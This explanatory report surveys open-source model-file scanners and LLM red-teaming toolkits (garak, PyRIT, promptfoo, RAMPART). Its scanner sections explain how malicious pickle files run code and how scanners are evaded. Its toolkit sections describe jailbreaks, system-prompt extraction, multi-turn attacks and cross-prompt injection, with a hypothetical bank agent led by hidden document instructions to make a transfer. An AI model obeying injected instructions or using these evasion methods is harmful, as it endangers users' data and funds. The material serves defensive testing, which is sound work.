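# Open-source scanners and attack toolkits released by AI security vendors

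## What the tools are and who releases them

Companies that sell AI security, and large technology firms that employ teams to attack their own AI systems, release some of their testing software for free. These free tools fall into two groups. A *model-file scanner* checks a saved machine-learning model for code that would run when someone loads the file. The best-known scanners are ModelScan, from the start-up Protect AI, and Fickling, from the consultancy Trail of Bits. A *large language model (LLM) attack toolkit* sends adversarial inputs to an LLM, or to an application that uses one, and grades the responses. The best-known toolkits are garak, from NVIDIA; PyRIT, from Microsoft; and promptfoo, from a start-up of the same name that OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026.

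Scanners and attack toolkits have little technology in common. A scanner reads a file without running the model inside it, while a toolkit needs a running system to send messages to and does not examine that system's files.

### A file that runs code when it is opened

People who build with machine learning usually use some models that others trained. They often download these from Hugging Face, a public site that hosts more than two million models. In *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Chhabria recalls from an earlier job in model scanning that teams downloaded models from public sites and treated them as inert data.

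Many popular model formats can contain executable code. A file in Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can run arbitrary code as soon as a program loads it. An attacker can therefore add malicious code to a model while saving it and wait for someone to download it. Protect AI's *Announcing ModelScan* compares such a model to a Trojan horse. The code runs on the victim's machine with the victim's access, so it can steal cloud passwords, copy the data that users send to the model, or alter the model's answers.

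McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, described a small test of the scanner for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes daily notes on security threats. He first scanned a model that judges whether text is positive or negative, and got a clean result. He then altered the file so that loading it would also read the secret credentials for his Google Cloud account. The altered model still returned the same prediction, so its output would not have warned a user, but ModelScan flagged the file as critical. This easy case, adapted from a demonstration that Protect AI supplies with the tool, illustrates a scanner's purpose but gives little evidence of how well one copes with an attacker who is trying to hide.

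Both Protect AI and Trail of Bits advise avoiding the problem by choosing a format that cannot hold code. Protect AI offers its scanner for the many cases where that is impractical, for example because a framework or supplier requires an unsafe format.

### A chatbot that gives away private data

The second problem can occur even when the model file is clean. Suppose a shop connects its support chatbot to the customer database so that it can answer questions about orders. A user who words a request cleverly enough may get the bot to print another customer's records. The fault lies in how the model responds to text and in how much the application lets it access. When Promptfoo announced its first outside funding in July 2024, it listed customer-service agents that reveal database information among the failures it wanted to catch, along with chatbots that promise free cars and homework tutors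 that offer political opinions.

Many of these attacks are *prompt injections*, in which an attacker tries to divert a model from its task by placing instructions in text it reads. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat or leave them in an email, document or support ticket that the system will fetch later. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) calls the second variant cross-prompt injection. This variant has become more serious with the spread of AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf by sending mail, running code or changing records. Besides printing something it should not, as a chatbot might, a diverted agent may take actions that are hard to undo.

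*Red teaming* is the practice of attacking one's own system to find such weaknesses. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *garak* that the term comes from warfare and spread through cybersecurity before people applied it to language models, where it usually means drawing out undesirable behaviour through conversation. In its original sense, red teaming is skilled, open-ended human work that is hard to repeat. The toolkits automate part of this work, and their makers differ in how much they expect from the automation.

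These tools automate testing partly because language models respond inconsistently. Conventional software tends to respond to the same attack in the same way each time, but a language model may refuse a request once and grant it on the next try, or respond differently after a small change of wording. Microsoft gave this as one reason for building PyRIT. Testers must try many approaches repeatedly to find a single kind of harm in a single chat interface, and doing this by hand for every kind of harm is slow. Microsoft says that in one exercise on a Copilot product, its team generated several thousand malicious prompts and graded the responses in hours instead of weeks. This comparison measures speed, not how many of the real weaknesses the automated run found.

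### Releases since 2021

Trail of Bits released Fickling in March 2021. Security specialists had long known that pickle was dangerous, and Python's documentation warned against loading pickle files from strangers. *Never a dill moment*, the Trail of Bits article that introduced the tool, pointed out that the machine-learning community was doing this every time it shared a model. Fickling translates a pickle file into readable Python without running it and flags some kinds of unsafe code. It can also insert code into a file, which lets testers make malicious samples. That January, Trail of Bits had taken its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They promised to consider more warnings but held that users must judge for themselves whether a model is trustworthy, which few users could do unaided.

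Microsoft published its first free attack tool, Counterfit, in the same year. Counterfit targets older kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers, and Microsoft later found that it did not suit generative AI.

Toolkits for language models appeared after ChatGPT had made such models common. piwheels' *garak*, a list of the package's releases, begins with version 0.9 on 12 June 2023. The project later moved to NVIDIA's GitHub account. Its front page there, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists Leon Derczynski as the copyright holder from 2023 and has a note for people who copied the code before the move. Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending it packets and studying the replies. They wanted red teamers to stop relying on Twitter and Discord for techniques and on academics to publish working code.

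ModelScan, which dates from 2023, extended scanning beyond pickle to the formats of the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and Keras. Protect AI promoted it in a press release on 5 October that year, along with two other free tools, NB Defense and Rebuff. NB Defense checks the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code, and Rebuff tries to detect prompt injections as they reach a live application.

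PyRIT followed on 22 February 2024. Microsoft's AI Red Team had started it in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts and added features as it needed them. In the announcement, Microsoft acknowledged garak as earlier work in the field.

Promptfoo's tool originally helped developers compare prompts and models. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they founded the company in 2024 to make such testing easy, and quickly realised that security and safety were the biggest obstacles to releasing AI products. The red-teaming features date from the middle of that year, when Promptfoo published a guide to automated attacks on an image generator (1 July) and new attack plugins for AI agents (14 August).

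A year later Promptfoo was working on both families of tools. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* for June 2025 describe improvements to ModelAudit, a model-file scanner inside its product, and in March 2026 the company released the scanner as a separate open-source project. Chhabria, who works on it, explains that Promptfoo could test how a running application behaved but could not tell whether the underlying model was safe to load. Malicious code in a model file does its damage before the application starts, so testing with hostile prompts can't prevent it.

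Microsoft released RAMPART on 20 May 2026. It builds on PyRIT, which security researchers use to probe finished systems, but is meant for engineers who are still writing theirs, and its tests run automatically whenever the code changes. The same test can pass once and fail the next time, so an engineer can set a threshold, for instance that an agent must act safely in at least 80 percent of runs. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the founder of Microsoft's AI Red Team, says the company's incident responders used RAMPART to generate 100 variants of one reported vulnerability and checked their fixes against all of them.

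### The makers and what they sell

All of these tools are open source, so anyone may read, run, change and share the code. ModelScan and garak use the Apache 2.0 licence, while Promptfoo uses the MIT licence for its toolkit and for ModelAudit. Both licences are permissive, so a company may build the code into a product and sell it without publishing its own additions. NVIDIA's *garak* website states that many companies have built successful products on the tool, but it names none.

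The makers earn money in different ways, which affects what a free tool can do for them. Protect AI, a start-up that sold only AI security, followed the *open core* model, in which a company offers a free open-source tool and sells a version with more features. In January 2024 it announced Guardian, a paid product built on ModelScan. Protect AI's *ModelScan* download page now recommends Guardian to readers who need more. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, has since bought Protect AI.

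Clients pay Trail of Bits to have its experts review their software for weaknesses. The company can use Fickling to advertise that expertise, but it does not depend on turning the tool's users into subscribers.

NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from chips, offers garak for free. The developers describe it as a research-led project. The toolkit works with models from many suppliers, including OpenAI, Cohere, Hugging Face and NVIDIA's own model service. In its guidance on red teaming, NVIDIA recommends garak to developers as a complement to human testers.

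Microsoft's free toolkit, PyRIT, has a cloud counterpart called the AI Red Teaming Agent, which Microsoft (2025) introduced in its Azure AI Foundry service. The agent applies PyRIT's attack strategies to a customer's model and reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grading software counts as successful.

Promptfoo was a venture-funded start-up like Protect AI, and it announced an enterprise version in August 2024, four weeks after its funding round. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company and continue the open-source project. The deal had not yet closed at the time. It would put the free toolkit under the ownership of an AI developer whose own models are among its obvious targets. *Red teaming*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, presents promptfoo alongside a managed service for enterprise customers.

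No vendor sells or promotes PickleScan, a scanner written by Matthieu Maitre, but Protect AI credits it as the inspiration for ModelScan. Hugging Face runs PickleScan as part of its own checks on uploaded models, so people see its results even if they have never installed a scanner. For this reason, researchers and rival makers usually compare against PickleScan to show that another scanner does better.

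### What the evidence has to settle

Most of what the public hears about these tools comes from their makers, who have products or reputations to promote, though some makers openly acknowledge the tools' limits. When Fickling finds nothing wrong with a file, it prints a warning that the file may still be unsafe. Microsoft says that PyRIT does not replace manual red teaming. How often does a scanner miss a malicious file or flag a harmless one, and how often does a toolkit mistake a refusal for a successful attack?

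It is also unclear who relies on the tools. A developer who tries garak once and a platform that scans every upload both count as users, but the platform has far more influence on security. Another open question is how much the tools add to shared knowledge, especially to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE. A toolkit whose users discover attacks missing from the catalogue adds more than one that only labels its findings with the catalogue's categories. Finally, it is unclear what the makers gain in paying customers, reputation or a sale of the company, and whether that gain leaves the free version weaker than it could be.

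## How model-file scanners decide that a file is dangerous

A pickle file is a small program. Comments in Python's source code describe it as a sequence of instructions, called *opcodes*, for a simple virtual computer called the pickle machine. The machine carries out each opcode once, from first to last, until it reaches one named STOP. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. It works mainly with a *stack*, a pile of objects that opcodes add to and remove from. When the machine stops, the loading program receives the object on top of the stack.

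Most opcodes only rebuild data. To restore a list, for example, the machine pushes an empty list onto the stack, pushes the items and appends them. But models also contain objects from libraries such as PyTorch, for which pickle has no dedicated opcodes, so it lets a file import a Python function and call it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) explains that the programmer of a class can name a function that rebuilds its objects, such as one that reads weights from a file. Python writes the function's name and arguments into the pickle when it saves the object, and calls the function when someone loads the file. An attacker can use the same feature to name a function that does something other than rebuild the object.

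A file that prints a greeting when someone loads it needs only five opcodes:

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports Python's `print` function and pushes it | `print` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the text "Hello World!" | `print`, the text |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a list of arguments | `print`, the arguments |
| REDUCE | Takes both off, calls `print` with the arguments and pushes the return value | the return value (`None`) |
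| STOP | Ends the program and hands back the top object | empty |

Trail of Bits used Fickling to add a greeting to a file that held a short list. Loading the file printed the greeting and then returned the list intact, so the greeting appeared before the loading program had received anything it could inspect. Instead of `print`, an attacker would import a function that runs operating-system commands. Trail of Bits points out that the import alone can be enough, because Python runs a module's own code when it imports the module.

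*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sensitive opcodes into those that import something, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. The last group matters because a file can use these opcodes to change settings in the program that is loading the model.

Python's developers stopped trying to make pickle loading safe in version 2.3 (2003). According to comments in the source code, they removed the existing safety tests because nobody had done a sufficient security analysis and no use of pickle justified doing one.

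### Formats that leave the program out

Some newer formats avoid the problem by restricting a file to data in a fixed layout. Hugging Face released *safetensors* in September 2022. A safetensors file contains a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a header that records where each block of numbers begins and ends. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so loading a file only requires copying numbers into memory. *GGUF*, released in August 2023, also holds weights and descriptive metadata, and many people use it to run large language models on their own machines.

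These formats store less than pickle does. A file of weights does not contain the code that arranges them into a working model, so the user needs a library to supply it. Many publishers still release pickle files, and some who have converted a model to safetensors keep the old pickle file beside the new one.

A safer format does not rule out every attack. A GGUF file can carry a chat template, which is text with placeholders that tells a program how to format a conversation for the model. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, a guide to its scanner's checks, warns that a template can run code if the program processing it allows this, and cites a 2024 vulnerability of this kind in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models. When Trail of Bits audited safetensors, it found a way to make *polyglots*, files that are valid in two formats at once. Such a file might load as a harmless model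 in one format and as a backdoored model in the other. The company reports in *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* that the problem has since been fixed.

### Lists of imports

A scanner has to work out what the program in a pickle would do without running it. Python's *pickletools* module can print a pickle's opcodes for a person to read. A scanner automates this work by finding the pickle data inside the model file, going through the opcodes and comparing each import with a list. It flags only the imports on the list if the list is a *denylist*, or every import not on it if the list is an *allowlist*.

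ModelScan mainly uses a denylist. According to Protect AI, the scanner reads a file one byte at a time, as if it were text, and looks for signatures of unsafe code. A scan therefore usually takes seconds, about as long as reading the file from disk. ModelScan ranks what it finds as critical, high, medium or low. The rank is based on the kind of code and doesn't show why someone put it there, and Protect AI advises users to ask the model's author. Protect AI also recommends scanning a downloaded model before loading it, and scanning any model after training and before deployment, in case someone altered the file in storage.

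PickleScan uses both kinds of list. It passes familiar harmless imports, reports known dangerous ones and marks unfamiliar ones as suspicious. It can scan local files, ZIP archives and web addresses. Its PyPI download page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, includes a sample scan of a model that imports `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code. The output shows the import's name and where the pickle is in the archive, but not the text that `eval` would run.

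A middle warning category for unfamiliar imports avoids calling them all malicious, but it leaves the user to decide whether the file is safe. Kellas and colleagues describe a language model with more than a million downloads that carried such a warning on Hugging Face. They found it harmless by reviewing its operations and then reading the source code of flair, the library that made it, which few people who download a model would do.

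### Fickling's two checks

Fickling goes further than collecting names by working through the opcodes symbolically in its own version of the pickle machine. Where the real machine would call a function, Fickling records the call and continues as if it had the result. From these records it builds a *syntax tree*, a structured representation of a Python program equivalent to the pickle. For the tampered list, the program had two lines. The first ran the print statement and stored its result in a variable, and the second built the list.

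Fickling's generic safety check then searches the tree for several warning signs, including imports or calls that can run code and variables that are assigned but never used. In an ordinary pickle, calls produce parts of the final object, so a call whose result is never used probably served some other purpose. Trail of Bits treats an unsafe import as much stronger evidence than an unused variable, but reports both because an unused variable can help an analyst understand a file whose maker tried to disguise it. The output contains an overall severity, an explanation and the code that triggered each finding.

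Fickling's check takes little account of what code is meant to do. In the print example, it flagged the file as almost certainly malicious, although the injected code only printed a greeting. The warning was still sensible because the code ran through `eval`, which has little legitimate use in a model file.

In 2025 Trail of Bits added a separate check for machine-learning files that relies on an allowlist. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues that nobody can compile a complete denylist, because it would have to cover every dangerous import in virtually every Python library. To test this, the company uploaded a malicious file to its own Hugging Face repository. The site's scanners did not flag the file, which would have fetched an attacker's model from the internet in place of the expected one.

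To build the allowlist, the team examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. Most used the same few imports, so a short list could cover them. An import had to meet four conditions to count as safe:

- It cannot run code or lead to code running, in any form.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or obtain references to ones already in memory.
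- It cannot start another round of loading, such as a pickle inside the pickle.

The developer turns this check on with one line near the start of a program. Fickling then replaces Python's normal pickle loader with its own, which compares each import with the allowlist as the file loads and stops with an error at the first import that isn't on the list. A developer who trusts a rejected file can add its imports to the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling* page warns that developers who do this must make sure the additions can't run arbitrary code, and says the company's team can review doubtful cases.

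The two checks can give different results for the same file. The machine-learning allowlist includes imports from common libraries such as PyTorch. Qin and colleagues ran the latest version in 2026 and found that the generic check accepts only a few of Python's built-in types, so it flags almost every real model. A report that Fickling passed or failed a model is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which check was used.

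### Checks beyond pickle

Other formats store code in different places, so a scanner needs a separate reader for each. Keras, for example, lets developers add a *Lambda layer*, a step in the model that consists of custom Python code. Palo Alto Networks, which now owns Protect AI, lists Lambda layers that run when someone loads the model as *PAIT-KERAS-100* in its threat database. The entry applies even when the layer contains no malicious code, so a match is a warning about what the format permits and doesn't imply that the author meant harm.

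TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a graph of operations. Most are mathematical, but the standard set also includes ReadFile and WriteFile. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TF-301* notes that operations like these run when someone uses the model to make a prediction, so a user may load the file without any sign of trouble. Protect AI's sample report shows ModelScan flagging a model that contains both operations, which together could read a user's Amazon cloud credentials and write them elsewhere.

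In March 2026 Chhabria counted more than 42 kinds of file that ModelAudit covers, compared with about eight for ModelScan and four for PickleScan. Fickling handles only pickle data and the PyTorch files that contain it. The ModelAudit count comes from the tool's own developer and includes archives and configuration files as well as models. A scanner that covers more formats does not necessarily read each one well.

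ModelAudit starts from an allowlist when it scans pickles. The list contains about 1,500 individually vetted imports, according to a Hacker News post by yashchhabria. The scanner also searches for web addresses, passwords, embedded executables and a second pickle encoded inside a text field. In archives, it looks for entries that would overwrite files elsewhere on the computer and for *compression bombs*, small files that expand until they exhaust memory.

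One of ModelAudit's checks examines the model's weights. A person who tampers with a model's training can give it a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, without adding any code to the file. The check compares the neurons in a layer and by default flags those whose weights lie more than three standard deviations from the norm, or whose pattern differs sharply from their neighbours'. Because this evidence is only statistical, the check may flag harmless neurons or miss a backdoor made by a careful attacker. Promptfoo switches it off by default for large language models, whose weights naturally vary more.

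More checks create more opportunities for error. Chhabria reports that the same scikit-learn model produces different opcodes depending on which library saves it, and that an allowlist suited to Python 3.10 might flag clean files made with 3.13. ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, lets a model keep its weights in a separate file, and legitimate references to such files set off a check for attempts to reach forbidden folders. The team removed these false alarms over several rounds of scanning real models. New library versions will cause more false alarms, so an allowlist needs ongoing maintenance, as a denylist does.

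### One harmless function, two false alarms

Python's `getattr` function fetches part of an object by name, such as the part of a neural-network object called "forward". Models that detect objects in images often rely on it, as do widely used libraries such as fastai, according to *Pickle-based model using getattr maliciously*, from the software supply-chain security vendor JFrog. `getattr` can also fetch the function in Python's operating-system module that runs commands.

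Denylist and allowlist scanners can both flag a harmless model while applying their rules correctly. Suppose a harmless object-detection model calls `getattr` to rebuild one of its layers. A denylist scanner reports a dangerous import because attackers use `getattr` and it is therefore on the denylist. An allowlist scanner also reports the import, because `getattr` is outside the accepted set. Trail of Bits' second condition requires the allowlist to leave the function out, since all it does is fetch attributes.

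Qin and colleagues manually inspected 21 popular models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious in any of them. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of object-detection models, and used `getattr` in the ordinary way. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling's generic check flagged all 21.

A scanner that uses a denylist passes an unfamiliar class from a specialist library because nobody has listed it as dangerous, so it can miss a class that offers a hidden way to run code. A scanner that uses an allowlist flags the class until somebody has reviewed it, even if the class is harmless.

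Changing the lists won't solve the `getattr` problem. If a user allowlists the function to clear a false alarm, the scanner will also accept malicious uses of it in later files. To tell safe calls from malicious ones, a scanner has to look at the arguments. JFrog says its scanner checks which attribute the code fetches, and from what object, before it classes the call as safe.

Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner based on this idea. It emulates the pickle machine and records each sensitive operation without performing it, then keeps only the steps that feed into something suspicious. In one malicious model, this reduced 258 recorded states to two, the import of `eval` and the call that gave it a string of code. DITTO then uses a large language model to assess whether the remaining steps look like the normal rebuilding of a model. In the team's own tests, DITTO produced far fewer false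 alarms than the older scanners, but its verdict depends on a language model whose answers can vary between runs.

Chhabria's examples of successful detections include two GPT-style models that ModelAudit rated critical and most other scanners passed. Both files load classes defined in their author's own script and call a PyTorch function that opens further saved data. Attackers use these patterns, but a hobbyist who saves an ordinary PyTorch model with plain pickle can produce them too. Chhabria does not identify any harmful action that the files perform, so the two files are better evidence that ModelAudit is strict than that the other scanners missed an attack.

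### What scanners miss

The simplest failure is a gap in the denylist. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-153* (2025), a September entry in a public vulnerability database, recorded that PickleScan compared module names exactly, so it flagged a dangerous package by its main name but passed the package's submodules. Other gaps involve indirection. A file imports a harmless-looking function that can look up a forbidden one, so the forbidden name appears only as text, if at all, rather than as an import. Chhabria's team reported a flaw of this kind that defeated PickleScan's whole denylist and received the maximum severity score of 10. By March 2026 Chhabria had counted more than 60 published security advisories for PickleScan and 12 for Fickling. The maintainers fixed the flaws that Chhabria's team reported, but each denylist fix blocks a route that somebody has already found.

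A scanner can also misread the program. An earlier version of Fickling left one type of function call out of its syntax tree if the file discarded the result, so the generic check missed the call. Qin and colleagues found a subtler case, involving some opcodes that identify an import by a number, which Python looks up in a table during loading. The number's meaning depends on the table's contents at that moment, so a scanner that doesn't track the table can't determine what the file will import. The team made two such test files. ModelScan scanned both and reported no problem. PickleScan flagged them for an unfamiliar import but did not identify the dangerous function behind it, and Fickling failed to read them because of a bug.

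A scanner can fail on some files before it reaches any opcodes. Machine-learning libraries pack pickle data into various archives, and a scanner must open each archive and find the same data in it that the library will. "PyTorch file" can refer to at least eight formats, by Trail of Bits' count. If PyTorch accepts a container that the scanner can't open, the scanner may miss a malicious pickle that PyTorch then loads. Qin and colleagues tried seven known examples of this mismatch, and all three older scanners failed to scan any of them. DITTO avoids the mismatch by letting the library open the file and intercepting the pickle data just before the library would run it.

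The result a scanner reports after such a failure matters because many companies run scanners automatically and let a file through when the result is clean. ModelScan returns different codes for a clean scan, an error and a scan that finds no supported files. A company that blocks files only when ModelScan reports a security problem would let files through in the last two cases. Promptfoo's *modelaudit-picklescan*, the part of ModelAudit that reads pickles, by default limits each scan to one hour and one million opcodes. If it reaches a limit or can't read part of a file, it may report what it has found so far, but it never returns a clean verdict. This prevents an attacker from getting a file approved by making it too large or too damaged to analyse.

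### Controlling the load

A scanner checks a file before it is loaded, and the user can ignore the warning. A *restricted loader* enforces its rules during loading, so it can block a forbidden import. Fickling's machine-learning check works this way, as does PyTorch's weights-only loader, which became the default in version 2.6. PyTorch's loader allows a small set of functions, nearly all from PyTorch itself, and rejects any file that needs others.

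For a user who needs the model, a refusal is more disruptive than a warning. Kellas and colleagues found that the PyTorch loader would reject at least one model in about 15 percent of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled. Some library developers respond by turning the protection off for everyone. Flair's loading function does this because flair models use functions outside PyTorch's list of allowed functions, so its users have to rely on scanners. Restricted loaders can also have vulnerabilities. Chhabria mentions one from 2025 that let malicious files get past the weights-only setting.

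A single list of permitted classes and functions for all models will be too narrow for some libraries and broader than others need. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which classes its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them, then permits only those during loading. Flair's functions are therefore available to flair models but not to models from other libraries. The method still rejects some harmless models, and an attacker might find a way to misuse the functions it permits.

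Runtime monitoring lets the file load and records what happens. Qin and colleagues left one such tool, ModelTracer, out of their comparison because it has to run a potentially malicious file to analyse it, which is unsafe on an ordinary computer. On an isolated machine, a monitor can observe a command or a network connection directly instead of inferring it from the name of an import. But it observes only one run, and Trail of Bits noted in 2021 that code in a pickle could check the time, the computer's name, its language setting or its network address before acting. A file that acts only on a particular company's machines would do nothing unusual in the test environment, though a scanner that reads the opcodes could still find the import.

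## How LLM attack toolkits generate and grade attacks

An LLM attack toolkit, unlike a model-file scanner, tests a running system. The toolkit or its user chooses an objective, such as making the target reveal private data. The toolkit then generates an input meant to achieve the objective, sends it to the target and grades the response. It records the result and either moves on to the next prepared input or uses the response to write a new one.

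Garak, PyRIT and promptfoo all work this way, but their makers use different names for the parts:

| Step | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an objective | Goal of a probe | Objective, often from a dataset | Plugin |
| Generate an input | Probe, sometimes altered by a buff | Dataset prompt or attacker model, sometimes altered by a converter | Plugin, delivered by a strategy |
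| Send it | Generator | Target | Target |
| Grade the response | Detector | Scorer | Grader |
| Record the result | Report and hit log | Memory | Report |

In garak, "generator" means the system under test, because that system generates the text. The attacks come from the probes.

Suppose a bank has an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The assistant can look up transactions in a database, but it should show customers only their own. The bank wants to know whether a customer could prompt the assistant to reveal someone else's. To test this, engineers first add a fake customer with one distinctive transaction to a copy of the database. If that transaction appears in a reply, the assistant has leaked data.

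### garak: a library of probes

Garak comes with a large library of ready-made attacks, called probes. NVIDIA counts more than 190 in version 0.18.0. Each looks for one kind of weakness, such as leaked data, prompt injection or invented facts. According to garak's guide *Writing a Probe*, contributors should state a probe's goal and the behaviour it tries to elicit, and link to a paper or post that describes the attack.

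By default, garak runs every active probe against the target and requests five replies to each prompt, down from ten in December 2024. A component called the *harness* checks the replies with the detectors that each probe's author recommended. Users can also add *buffs*, which paraphrase, translate or encode the prompts before garak sends them. Derczynski and colleagues compare buffs to fuzzing, a software security technique in which testers vary a program's input until it fails.

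Garak writes every prompt, reply and grade to a report file and copies the successful attacks to a separate *hit log*. It also produces a web page that grades the target from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). According to garak's *Reporting*, some of these grades depend only on the target's own results, and others on how it compares with recently tested models. When garak combines grades, it keeps the lowest, so good results elsewhere can't hide a serious failure.

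Derczynski and colleagues warned in 2024 against treating garak's results as a benchmark. Users choose different probes, and a reply that counts as a failure in one application may be acceptable in another. Garak's comparative grades can reveal an unusually weak model, but a bank can't use them to determine whether its assistant is safe enough to release.

To test the assistant, an engineer would connect garak to its web interface and could run the standard probes unchanged. Some try to extract the system prompt, the developers' hidden instructions to the model. Others check whether the assistant obeys instructions buried in a document. But the standard probes contain nothing about the bank's customers or the planted transaction, so the engineer would have to write a new probe to cover these, plus a short detector that searches the replies for the transaction.

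A newer feature should make garak easier to fit to an application. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes the feature as experimental and incomplete as of July 2026. The feature separates an attack's *technique* (how the request is delivered, such as through role-play) from its *intent* (the behaviour the attacker wants). Garak can then try one technique on many behaviours, or many techniques on one behaviour, and report the results as a grid. The design also calls for checking whether the target shows the behaviour when simply asked. If the bank's assistant gave out other customers' transactions on request, a successful role-play attack would not show whether the role-play had any effect.

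Garak has also expanded in other ways since the 2024 paper. All its probes were then in English, and the developers left out weaknesses in the wider system, such as poor access controls. Garak can now translate prompts and test agents and models that accept images or audio. Cankurt's *Garak* (2026), a review on the application-security site AppSecSanta, lists two additions in version 0.15.0, a probe that attacks over several turns of conversation and another that tests the tools available to an agent.

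### PyRIT: parts for building an attack

PyRIT is less a fixed set of tests than a kit for building them. Microsoft compares its components to Lego bricks, because users can swap or skip almost any of them:

- *Targets* receive the messages. A target is usually a language model, but it can also be a storage account in which the attack leaves a poisoned document for a model to read later.
- *Datasets* supply objectives, starting prompts and templates.
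- *Converters* change a prompt's form. They can translate it, rephrase it, turn it into a Word document or lay it over an image, and a user can chain several together.
- *Attacks* combine the other components and run the whole process.
- *Scorers* grade the responses, for example as true or false or on a numerical scale. A scorer can use a language model, Microsoft's content-safety service or the user's own code.
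- *Memory* keeps the conversations and scores in a database, where other components can look up earlier messages.

PyRIT's developers used to call attacks *orchestrators*, a name that still appears in older descriptions of the tool.

A single-turn attack sends one message. In a typical multi-turn attack, a second language model plays the attacker. It receives an objective and writes a first message, then reads each reply from the target and writes the next message until a scorer reports success or the conversation reaches its limit. In *Crescendo*, one of the multi-turn attacks in PyRIT, the attacker model begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. In *Tree of Attacks*, it tries several lines of questioning and drops the unpromising ones.

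PyRIT can also prepare a conversation without contacting the real target. Microsoft's programming reference page *pyrit executor attack* describes a function that uses one language model as both the attacker and a simulated target, for three turns by default. PyRIT returns the conversation as a set of prompts that a later attack can use.

To test the bank's assistant, a tester would set the goal of getting another customer's transactions, choose an attacker model and allow perhaps five turns. If the assistant refused on the first turn, the attacker model could try a different story on the second. The scorer could be a language model that judges whether the reply reveals private data, or a few lines of code that search for the planted transaction. Afterwards, the tester could read the whole conversation in PyRIT's memory and see which turn worked.

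Users of Microsoft's *PyRIT* no longer need to write code for every test. The download page for version 1.2.1 lists a command-line scanner and a graphical interface alongside the Python framework. The scanner suits repeated assessments and can combine ready-made attacks and datasets to cover hundreds of objectives. The graphical interface, CoPyRIT, is for people who want to write the attacks themselves. Microsoft's AI Red Team combines automated and manual testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the team's move from entirely manual probing to red teaming supported by automation.

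### promptfoo: attacks written for one application

A promptfoo user describes an application in a configuration file, and promptfoo generates attacks tailored to that application. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists the target, purpose, plugins and strategies as the most important settings.

The *purpose* is a plain-language description of what the application is for. Promptfoo passes it to the language model that writes the attacks. For the bank, it might state that the assistant serves retail customers and may discuss only the accounts of whoever is logged in. If the user leaves the purpose out, promptfoo infers one from the application's prompts.

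Each *plugin* covers one kind of weakness. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157, which range from database attacks to wrong drug dosages and contracts that a chatbot has no authority to make. Eleven draw on existing research datasets. Most of the others generate new prompts, and many do so on Promptfoo's servers, even in the free edition. Users can also supply their own prompts, or write a rule and have promptfoo generate attempts to break it.

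A *strategy* determines how promptfoo delivers a plugin's prompts. By default, promptfoo sends them as written and also applies two jailbreak strategies, which rework a prompt to get past the model's refusals.

The bank would select the plugins that test for unauthorised access to data. Promptfoo advises users to leave out tests that can't apply, such as access-control tests for a model with no application around it, or for an application in which every user has the same role. The bank's assistant has a database and many separate customers, so access-control tests do apply to it. The prompts would refer to accounts and statements without further work from the engineer.

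The grader could still misjudge the replies, for example by treating a customer's own transactions as a leak. Promptfoo lets the user write guidance for the grader, which overrides the standard criteria where the two conflict. The user can also supply sample replies, each with a verdict and a reason. The bank could specify that the assistant may discuss the logged-in customer's transactions. A team could also use the guidance to make its own test easier to pass, so anyone who reviews the results should read it too.

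### RAMPART: attacks as routine software tests

Microsoft's RAMPART is meant to address a problem with one-off attack runs. Developers can fix a weakness that a run finds, then accidentally reintroduce it months later. The name stands for Risk Assessment & Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming, according to Microsoft's *RAMPART* download page. The software was still at version 0.1.0 in November 2026.

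An engineer writes each test in *pytest*, a Python testing framework, and connects it to the agent with a small piece of code called an adapter. RAMPART uses PyRIT to supply the attack and runs the interaction. Its evaluators then check which tools the agent used and what changed as a result. The engineer can define safe behaviour by combining several conditions with "and" or "or". Each test passes or fails, so the team's build system can block any code change that fails it.

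Suppose the bank's assistant can also make transfers, and a red teamer finds that instructions hidden in an uploaded document can trigger one. An engineer could write a test that gives the assistant such a document, asks for a summary and fails if the assistant calls the transfer tool. The test would catch the transfer even if the summary looked normal. Microsoft expects engineers to add such tests after each red-team finding or incident, and whenever they give an agent a new tool or data source. RAMPART's coverage is most mature for cross-prompt injections like this one.

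PyRIT alone is less suited to the transfer test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT tests how models behave and has no built-in way to run an agent, call its tools or check that the surrounding system enforces its limits.

### Fixed prompts and attacks that adapt

A *static attack* uses prompts written before the test, so the target's replies don't affect them. In an *adaptive attack*, each new message depends on the replies so far. Many of promptfoo's plugins have features of both, because a language model writes the prompts for a particular application but finishes before the test begins.

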